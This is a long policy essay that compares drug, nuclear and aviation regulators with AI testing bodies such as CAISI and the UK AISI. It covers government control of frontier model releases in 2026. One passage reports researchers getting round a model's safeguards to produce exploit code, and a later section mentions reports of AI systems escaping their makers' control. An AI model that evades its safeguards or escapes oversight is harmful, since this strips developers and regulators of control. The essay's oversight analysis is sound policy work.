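Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in a British medical journal that linked thalidomide to nerve damage, and she asked Richardson-Merrell for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company had none. The German manufacturer withdrew the drug in November 1961, and Richardson-Merrell dropped its application the following March. Worldwide, thalidomide caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children. The United States had 17 known cases, partly because the company had been free to give doctors more than two million tablets for experimental use.

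Kelsey's training enabled her to see which evidence was missing, even though she did not know that thalidomide harmed unborn children. She had no special protection from politicians, but her superiors backed her, and the rule on incomplete applications let her keep refusing approval. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. American law on AI is looser than the drug law of 1960, since a developer can release a model without even the 60-day wait that law imposed.

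### Faster approvals after 1992

The FDA became slower to approve drugs after the 1962 law. Olson (2002), in *How Have User Fees Affected FDA*, describes delay as a problem since the mid-1970s and notes that scholars partly blamed the agency's fear of approving a drug that might later cause a tragedy. The agency was also short of money, and by the late 1980s it had a backlog of applications.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviews. In return, the agency agreed to review the most important drugs within six months and the rest within twelve. A 1997 law shortened the twelve-month deadline to ten. The FDA had to finish nine out of ten reviews on time or risk losing the money. The fee for an application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to almost $2.4 million by 2016, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review written for emergency doctors. The FDA used the money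 to increase its reviewing staff by about 77 per cent.

*Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) examined all 1,355 new drugs that the agency approved between 1980 and 2022. It split the period into three, at the 1992 law and at a 2012 law that widened the faster routes to approval.

| Period | New drugs approved per year | Median review time |
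|---|---|---|
| 1980 to the 1992 law | 23.1 | 26.6 months |
| 1992 law to the 2012 law | 29.8 | 12.9 months |
| 2012 law to 2022 | 45.0 | 9.9 months |

Fees probably explain much of this, but some of the improvement may have come earlier. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1995) found that average approval times fell from 33 months for applications submitted in 1987 to 19 months for those submitted in 1992. The FDA must have finished many of the 1992 applications after fee revenue started to arrive, so the effect of the fees is hard to separate from any earlier improvement.

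Critics feared that faster reviews would let dangerous drugs through. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) compared the eight years before the law with the eight years after it and found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had risen only slightly, from 3.10 to 3.47 per cent. Within the later period, however, the share rose from 1.56 per cent for drugs approved from 1993 to 1996 to 5.34 per cent for those approved from 1997 to 2000. The FDA objected that a few withdrawals could swing these percentages. Lurie (2002) took GAO's figures as support for the critics in *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate of Drug Withdrawals*. His organisation, the consumer group Public Citizen, had surveyed FDA doctors in 1998 and learned of 27 recent approvals that the reviewing doctors had opposed.

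Better evidence comes from the FDA's review deadlines. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay et al., 2012) found that the agency approved many drugs just before the deadline. Under the six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, a pattern that did not exist before the law set deadlines.

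One study followed 337 drugs after the FDA approved them. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later needing a severe safety warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Withdrawals are rare, so the absolute difference is smaller than the second figure may suggest. If 2 per cent of other drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons, about 12 per cent of the last-minute ones would be.

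The FDA disputed an earlier version of this research in 2008. According to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*, the agency also found more withdrawals among last-minute approvals, but the difference could have been due to chance. Another explanation is that difficult drugs might take longer to review and be riskier regardless of deadlines. Carpenter's team considers last-minute approvals alongside drugs that spent about as long under review before the law, and the similar results make that explanation less likely. The team accepts that deadlines may do more good than harm because patients get useful drugs sooner.

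The fees had other drawbacks. GAO found that food and medical devices got a smaller share of the FDA's budget and that some reviewers gave up training to meet their targets. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues add that the evidence behind approvals has weakened. Since 1997, for example, the FDA can accept one good clinical trial plus supporting evidence, where it used to expect two trials. An AI agency would probably also work faster with more staff and a deadline, but its testers might rush in the final week. The 30-day period in President Trump's June order is much shorter than any of the FDA's deadlines.

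### Publishing the vaccine standard in 2020

In September 2020 the FDA was preparing guidance on the evidence it would want before allowing emergency use of a COVID-19 vaccine. It planned to ask companies to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose. According to The Pantagraph's *White House blocks FDA guidelines*, Peter Marks, the official in charge of vaccines, explained that the most serious side effects often appear within several weeks. The wait also made approval before the 3 November presidential election unlikely.

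On 5 October, The New York Times (2020) reported that the White House had blocked the guidance. Officials told the newspaper that President Trump, his chief of staff and his son-in-law Jared Kushner had all called Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner, to urge him to speed up approvals.

The next morning the FDA published briefing papers for the 22 October meeting of its vaccine advisory committee, a panel of outside experts. The papers included five pages of advice to vaccine makers (RAPS, *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance*, 2020). In an appendix, the FDA asked for "a median follow-up duration of at least two months" (quoted in Fierce Pharma, *After White House seeks to block tougher COVID-19 vaccine guidelines, FDA releases them*). The White House cleared the guidance shortly afterwards (The Washington Post, *White House clears Food and Drug Administration coronavirus vaccine standards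 it tried to derail*). The FDA formally issued it within hours, Zimmer and Weiland (2020) reported, and Trump called it "another political hit job" that evening.

Publication worked because the White House could block formal guidance but did not control the committee's papers. Vaccine makers already knew the standard, as BioPharma Dive noted, so the new readers were mostly doctors, journalists and the committee itself, who could now check whether any vaccine met it. Blocking the guidance no longer kept the standard secret, and officials who approved a vaccine early would have had to explain why in public. The FDA authorised the first vaccine on 11 December.

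The FDA won this dispute even though its guidance was not binding and the President could have fired Hahn at any time. It needed a scheduled public meeting and staff willing to anger the White House. Its expertise had not been enough earlier that year, when it allowed emergency use of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine and of plasma from recovered patients on much weaker evidence. An AI testing body could copy the successful arrangement by publishing its standards before testing a model and presenting its results to an outside panel on a fixed date.

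### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission both to help companies build nuclear power stations and to make sure the stations were safe. Like Britain's agriculture ministry before the BSE crisis, it therefore had a reason to play down dangers. At hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, some of the commission's own experts said they doubted its safety rules, and critics accused it of suppressing such doubts.

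An October 1974 law abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. Its research and promotional work went to a new energy agency, which later became part of the Energy Department. Safety regulation went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. The NRC's five members serve staggered five-year terms, and the law allows the president to remove them only for cause.

The split did not immediately change how the regulator behaved, since it inherited staff and habits from the old commission. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential inquiry led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived at the NRC, and that the agency concentrated on licensing new plants and neglected those already running. A valve failure like the one at Three Mile Island had occurred at an Ohio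 plant eighteen months before the accident, and the NRC had not made sure that other operators learned from it.

Later critics complained that the NRC was too slow. NuScale applied for approval of a small reactor design at the end of 2016 and did not get final certification until January 2023. The NRC's staff had the same reason for caution as the FDA's. For most of its history, the NRC also charged applicants by the hour and had no binding deadline, whereas the FDA had to meet deadlines to keep its fees.

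The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is only partly to blame for how few reactors the United States has built. It licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in February 2012, just under four years after the application. The first did not start commercial operation until July 2023, mainly because construction went badly. High costs, cheap gas and slow growth in demand for electricity discouraged other projects, although builders blame safety rules for some of those costs.

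In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and the following month he fired one of its members, Christopher Hanson. Safety regulation has remained separate from the promotion of nuclear power for half a century, but this did not protect commissioners from being fired.

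### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. The agency has never had enough engineers to check every part, so the law lets it appoint a manufacturer's employees to do some of the checking on its behalf. At Boeing, the unit that did this work had about 1,500 people. Boeing paid and managed them, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw their work.

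The 737 MAX was a new version of an old airliner, with larger engines that changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. The system relied on a single sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Late in development, Boeing let MCAS move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. Key FAA officials did not learn of the change, and the agency agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

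By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the Boeing 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The agency certified the aircraft in March 2017. Two of the planes then crashed, a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both times, a faulty sensor reading had activated MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down, and the pilots could not regain control.

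An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not evaluated MCAS as a complete system and that its staff knew too little about it. A House committee that investigated for eighteen months blamed Boeing's mistaken assumptions and secrecy, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". In a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf, 39 per cent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

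After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency told pilots how to respond to a failure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It did not publish the estimate, which came out at a congressional hearing in December 2019, nine months after the second crash. Airlines and foreign regulators might have acted sooner if they had seen it.

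The FAA had used delegation for decades, and no passenger on a scheduled American airline died in an accident between February 2009 and April 2018, so delegation alone does not explain the failure. But with the MAX, the FAA no longer knew enough about the aircraft to notice what Boeing had left out. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and requires manufacturers to disclose systems such as MCAS. AI testers could make the same mistake if a developer changes a model between their tests and its release, so they need the right to be told about late changes and to repeat their tests.

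### An investigator that cannot give orders

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends ways to prevent them. It began inside the Transportation Department in 1967, and Congress made it fully independent in 1975 because it often had to criticise the department's agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration. It can demand records and testimony and take charge of wreckage, but it cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline. It publishes its findings, and the department must reply to its recommendations within 90 days.

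The National Transportation Safety Board did not certify the 737 MAX, so it could criticise the process without admitting a mistake of its own. In September 2019 it published seven recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration. It found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond quickly and correctly to MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight control software, and had not tested how they would cope with several alarms that a faulty sensor could set off at once.

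The US National Transportation Safety Board reports that recipients act on more than four-fifths of its recommendations. That is a good record for a body that cannot give orders, though the figure includes easy recommendations as well as hard ones. The board's worst setbacks involved expensive safety measures. After a fatal collision in Connecticut in 1969, it began urging railways to install equipment that could stop a train automatically. Congress did not require the equipment until 2008, after another collision killed 25 people in California, and the railways finished installing it in December 2020.

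Unlike AISI, which has to ask developers for access, the board has a legal right to evidence. The board usually starts work after an accident, when the public is already paying attention. A warning about a model that has not yet hurt anyone will be easier for politicians to ignore. The board is not completely independent of industry or politicians. Manufacturers supply experts to its investigations, and Trump dismissed its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

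### Comparing many agencies

Carrigan and Poole (2015) describe agency independence as trading some accountability for stability and expertise. Some political scientists have compared large numbers of agencies, because a few famous cases cannot show how often the gains outweigh the loss.

Lewis (2007), in *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, asked whether political appointees or career officials run government programmes better. President George W. Bush's budget office had scored programmes from 0 to 100, using 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about their purpose, planning, management and results. Lewis matched 614 programmes to the 245 people who ran the bureaus responsible for them.

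Programmes under career managers scored about 70 on average, against about 64 under Senate-confirmed appointees. After Lewis controlled for differences such as programme type and budget, programmes under appointees still scored 5 to 6 points lower, a modest gap roughly equal to that between the 90th and 95th percentiles. Career managers had served for an average of 38 months, compared with 20 for Senate-confirmed appointees, and had more often worked in the bureau before. Longer service and previous work in the bureau were both associated with higher scores, while business experience made no clear difference. Programmes whose heads had fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher than others, but they made up only 7 per cent of the sample.

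These differences may have other causes. Appointees ran programmes with much larger budgets, which may have been harder to manage in ways the scores did not capture. Presidents might also give appointees the most troubled programmes. Lewis tested for this and found no sign that it distorted his results, but such tests can miss a distortion. The White House budget office helped to set the scores, so they partly reflect what it valued. If it was biased, it probably favoured the president's appointees, which would make the true gap larger. *Presidential Patronage Makes for Bad Managers* (The Monkey Cage, 2013) summarises a later study of 1,016 programmes, which found that those run by people from the president's campaign or party scored lower than those run by other appointees or career officials.

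In *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*, Koop and Hanretty (2018) studied competition authorities, which investigate cartels and mergers, in 30 OECD countries from 2005 to 2014. They measured independence by reading each authority's law for features such as long terms of office and limits on dismissal. They measured quality using a trade publication's annual ratings of one to five stars, which were based on a survey of lawyers and economists who deal with the authorities and on the publication's own judgement.

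An authority that was average in every respect had a 20 per cent chance of being rated at least four stars. Moving its legal independence into the top fifth raised that to just over 40 per cent, a bigger gain than hiring 100 more staff produced. Stronger legal powers, such as the right to impose fines, helped about as much as independence. Requiring authorities to send politicians plans, budgets and reports did not improve the ratings and may have lowered them, perhaps because the paperwork took up staff time.

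This study does not prove causation either. A country that cares about competition may both give its authority independence and hire better people, and allowing for the general quality of its government removes only part of that problem. Lawyers may also give higher ratings to authorities they already think of as independent. The study left out authorities inside ministries, so it compares more independent bodies with less independent ones, but not with government departments. Germany's cartel office is an exception to the pattern, as its legal independence was well below average but it had four stars at the start of the period and five at the end.

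## The United States: testing in one department, decisions in the White House

CAISI has none of the legal independence that Koop and Hanretty measured in competition authorities, so its influence has always depended on whoever runs the Commerce Department and the White House. In its first two and a half years it gained skilled staff and early access to the leading developers' models. In June 2026 the government began holding models back from the public, and a small group of senior officials made those decisions with little visible help from CAISI's testers.

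### From safety institute to standards centre

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions. In 2024 NIST signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for publishing the results and did not cover the other leading developers.

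President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office but kept the institute. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, he complained about regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. The centre continued testing models, though many people had expected it to give up safety work. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

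In April 2026 Collin Burns, a well-regarded specialist and former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Earlier in the year the administration had labelled the company a supply chain risk because it would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose" (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Chris Fall succeeded Burns and resigned in July. Since then NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also been CAISI's acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

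CAISI's access to models grew during Fall's short time in charge. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two agreements from 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* describes this as a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the department's website without explanation. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the page showed an error message instead. Nobody has reported that the agreements ended.

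The deletion came during an argument about who should test AI. That spring Anthropic had shown a limited group of organisations a model called Mythos, which was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and officials in Washington were alarmed. National security aides wanted the intelligence agencies to do more of the testing, while Commerce officials wanted to keep it. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, quotes one person who called the dispute a "knife fight". The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a third group of officials who wanted as little regulation as possible, and reports that Trump dropped an executive order on the subject at the last minute.

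### What Executive Order 14409 assigns to whom

Trump signed a version of that order on 2 June 2026. Its third section gave officials 60 days to build a classified set of tests for models' hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design, by the same deadline, a voluntary scheme for developers to show such models to the government early. The published text divides the work as follows:

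| Task | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified cyber tests | Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA | The National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, and Commerce through NIST |
| Set the threshold | The NSA's director | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War |
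| Design the voluntary scheme | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, together with developers | The same officials as for the cyber tests |

The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The science adviser is Michael Kratsios, who also runs OSTP. Commerce had held the government's agreements to test new models since 2024, but the order does not name CAISI and lets Commerce only advise on the tests and the scheme. The NSA's director does not have to consult Commerce about the threshold.

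The NSA is well suited to this work, since few organisations know more about breaking into computers. But the order covers only cyber capabilities. It does not provide for testing whether a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, which CAISI also works on. The most natural reading of the order is that the NSA's director sets the threshold. Developers may then "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a particular model is above it, but the order does not specify which official gives them the answer.

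The government gets up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer gives it to the first "other trusted partners", such as a bank looking for security flaws in its own software. Public release could come much later. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, according to Gizmodo.

Section 3 ends with a rule against reading it as authority for compulsory licences, permits or advance clearance of new models. This gives developers limited protection because the rule applies only to that section. Another part of the order preserves departments' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports.

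The order provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the order left unclear which organisations should do technical work such as developing the tests, and that a voluntary scheme will miss any large developer that stays out.

### The halt to publication

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested while the administration implemented the order. CAISI could still test models and share its results within the government. Gizmodo's summary of the story names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The instruction came amid growing concern that models like Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that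 carrying out the President's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed report on how a model broke into a network could show criminals how to do the same, and a list of test tasks would let developers train their models to pass. Neither reason requires stopping every report, because CAISI could have left out the tasks and published a short account of what it tested and how worried it was.

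The halt is harder to defend for Chinese models that anyone can download. CAISI had published an evaluation of one, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, on 1 May. Foreign governments can test such a model, so secrecy protects little, while American companies lose a warning about software they may be using. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, made much the same point in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, so the halt drew objections from the President's own party as well as from his critics. Budd praised the NSA's expertise and asked that CAISI work alongside it and publish "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

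The 60 days ran out on 1 August. In early November the Associated Press reported that CAISI was still not publishing its research, so a pause meant to cover the order's introduction had lasted at least five months. In 2020 the FDA published its vaccine standard despite a similar block by including it in the papers for a scheduled public meeting. CAISI had no such meeting, and its acting head was already running another institute.

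### Taking Mythos and Fable offline

On 9 June, the same day as the Journal's story, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

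Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Lutnick. It was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign nationals, even those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, access to either model. It could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone.

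The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of the reason for the directive. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to a Reuters story carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It believed the government was reacting to Amazon's discovery, which Anthropic considered minor. The company later reported that every model it tried, including several weaker ones, could produce the same attack code. Nobody outside the company has published a check of that result. If the result is right, suspending access to Fable did very little to keep that capability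 from foreign intelligence services, although they might have wanted the model for other things.

Officials made the decision quickly and consulted few others. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the controls and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Ordinary export licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Transformer, citing Politico, lists seven officials who joined the first discussions: Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick, Kessler and three White House aides. None of the seven worked for CAISI.

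Fall was briefed on the model's abilities, and CAISI seems to have tested it some days before it went offline. The following Monday, Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But in Transformer's account, it was Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access, while economic adviser Ryan Baasch argued for terms that suited the industry. Bessent and Cairncross also fell out. Axios reported that Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved, and that Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency.

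Kessler gave the committee a different account. He declined to confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House, but said the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on any phone call. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job. Kessler spoke publicly under his own name, whereas most accounts of the testers' exclusion come from anonymous officials. But he was defending his own department, and S&P Global's account of the hearing does not include what CAISI had found.

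The only public statement of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic, the company it was testing. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had a strong incentive to quote the most flattering part. CAISI could not publish its own version, so readers cannot tell what qualifications it made, or whether it already held that view on 12 June.

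On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos to a list of approved organisations, after his department had assessed the risk of the model reaching the wrong people, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that, by its own figures, blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more requests that were harmless. The episode therefore produced a safeguard, but it left most customers without either model for 18 days and made Fable somewhat less useful.

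### The delay of GPT-5.6

Before the Anthropic dispute was over, Cairncross's office and OSTP asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), published on 25 June, describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

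OpenAI agreed, but made clear it would have preferred a normal launch. It announced the wider release on 7 July. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, relays a report that the White House cleared the launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives. But according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July, a White House official disputed that the government had given any approval, saying OpenAI did not need it.

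The official was legally right, because no law required OpenAI to wait, but in practice the scheme is barely voluntary. The administration had shut down a competitor's product two weeks earlier, and Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the June order.

The denial also makes the decision hard to examine, because if nobody approved the release, nobody has to explain which tests the model passed or who ran them. Transformer reports that CAISI had only a marginal role in this decision too. The two offices that made the request are coordinating offices, but here they were deciding on one company's product, the kind of decision for which Kagan's defence of presidential control is weakest.

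### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it would not disclose the contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the June order classifies the cyber tests and restricts who may learn the threshold, but does not classify the framework. An official answered that the government was not going to "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

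Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework. Officials showed companies the final text at a meeting in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it, so the firms supposed to follow it had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the meetings and spoke to Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August. They said it covers closed models, which stay on the developer's computers, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to send models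 that were nearly ready for release, since results from an early version may not apply to the final one. Various officials carry out the review, and no single agency is in charge.

Transformer had heard in July that CAISI would play a "crucial" role, and Reuters reported in October that it had a part in the framework. But when several officials review a model together under unpublished rules, outsiders cannot find out whether the testers' view carries more weight than anyone else's. The final text also had no process for companies to tell the public about accidents involving models they had not yet released.

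The secrecy drew criticism from both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected that a rulebook known only to tech companies does not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants fewer rules, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Fortune (2026) quotes both, along with Representative Lori Trahan, who has proposed a law to put civilians in charge. In another Fortune (2026) article, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling". Fortune could not establish whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid outside advice or something else.

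### Moving the testers closer to the President

In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. At the start of October he announced a Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

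The Force is supposed to put the pact with six developers into practice. By early November, the administration had not said how it would check companies' compliance. Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Such a body might have plenty of expertise and money, but companies would in effect be setting the standards for their own products, and CAISI is the obvious candidate to check them.

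About a week after the announcement, a plan emerged to have three senior CAISI officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The Information attributed the plan to a White House official. Reuters repeated the story but could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department. The three officials' names are not public.

On 8 November the Associated Press published a similar account, carried by ABC News, of informal reporting to a White House office. Its two sources were former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect people still working at the centre. The story does not identify the office or explain whether this was a looser form of the October plan. CAISI's staff were probably being drawn towards the White House, since one report cites a current White House official and the other cites two former officials, but the details are much less certain. The White House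 did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, and pointed instead to the Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his outside science advisers.

An informal arrangement is bad for testers even if everyone involved means well. A formal transfer would produce a document that Congress could ask for and that would show who may change a report. Without one, a tester who gets a call from the White House asking for softer wording may not know whether the request is an order. A permanent director could take that question to the commerce secretary, but CAISI has had no permanent director since July.

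The centre also has little money. Congress gives it $10 million a year, and a government technology fund has lent it another $10 million, spread over two years, so Transformer puts its funding for 2026 at about $15 million. A bill in Congress would raise its budget to $20 million. By early November, nobody had reported that closeness to the President had brought the centre any more money.

### Politics, security and the missing assessments

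Critics say the government pushed its experts aside. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), written a few days after the export controls, argues that the administration's openness to outside interests undermines trust in its oversight. Burns's removal and Amazon's direct access to a cabinet member both support this view. Secrecy does not easily explain the deletion of the web page, since the department itself had announced the agreements a week earlier.

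The events of June fit less well with the critics' more specific fear, that officials will mute findings to please the technology industry. The administration took Anthropic's best models off the market and then delayed OpenAI's. Those are among the toughest actions any government has taken against AI developers. They could still have been political, since the administration disliked Anthropic and may have been readier to act against it. But it was cautious with OpenAI too, and it allowed Anthropic's models back on the market within three weeks.

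Defenders can also point out that testing could not have settled these cases. CAISI can measure how well a safeguard resists attack, but intelligence agencies have to judge whether Chinese military intelligence is likely to get hold of a model, and elected leaders have to decide how much of that risk to accept. A decision that went against CAISI's advice could therefore have been proper. Senior officials' involvement also led Anthropic to produce a new safeguard in under three weeks, which a small centre without legal powers could not have achieved by asking.

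This defence justifies the decisions better than the secrecy around them. National security may justify a classified threshold, but it does not obviously justify hiding an unclassified framework or withholding even a summary of tests on a Chinese model. Central control also did not bring the coordination that its supporters promise. Bessent, Cairncross, Lutnick and Wiles were all involved in the June decisions, and two of them were quarrelling over who should lead. Freeman and Rossi assume a single arbiter when they argue for having one. Clayton's appointment may provide a single arbiter, though it also puts an intelligence chief above the civilian testers.

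No public source claims that anyone altered a CAISI finding, but that is weak reassurance because the centre stopped publishing in June and outsiders have had nothing to compare since. The most useful missing evidence is whatever CAISI told Lutnick about Fable before 12 June. If the centre warned him that the safeguards were inadequate, Kessler's testimony is broadly right and the testers had more influence than reporters thought. If it told him that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, he overrode his own experts without saying so. A congressional committee could ask for that assessment, in closed session if necessary, and check its date against that of Lutnick's letter.

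## Influence without legal powers in Britain, legal powers in the European Union

While CAISI's view of Fable stayed inside the US government, Britain's AISI kept publishing. In November 2026 it warned the prime minister that AI might advance beyond human control, and anyone could read the warning the next day. Yet AISI has no more legal power than CAISI to make a company hand over a model. The European Union does have that power and has given the work to the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, where politicians take the final decisions. Neither AISI nor the EU AI Office is independent of the executive, so comparing them helps to show what difference legal power makes on its own.

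### From a Downing Street meeting to the Cabinet Office

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces AISI to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating. That year, a government taskforce was responsible for building the first team in any G7 government able to evaluate the most advanced models, finding uses for AI in public services, and strengthening Britain's own AI industry and research. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reports that in November 2023 the government gave the testing to a new institute and left the other work with policy officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute was part of the same department, but the split gave the testing team its own purpose.

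The Labour government that took office in 2024 planned to go further. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised a law that would make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund and oversee but do not direct day to day. The law had still not arrived in November 2026, when *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI.

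The AI Security Institute (AISI) was easy to move because it had no statutory basis. When Burnham broke up the science department in July 2026, official accounts differed on where AISI would go. According to the UK government's fact sheet of 22 July, responsibility for it would pass to the Cabinet Office. Two days later, the Cabinet Office announced that responsibility would pass to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. At the end of November, AISI's own website still placed it in the science department. The first two accounts may be consistent, since the new office includes core Cabinet Office functions, but they do not make clear which official can change AISI's budget or priorities.

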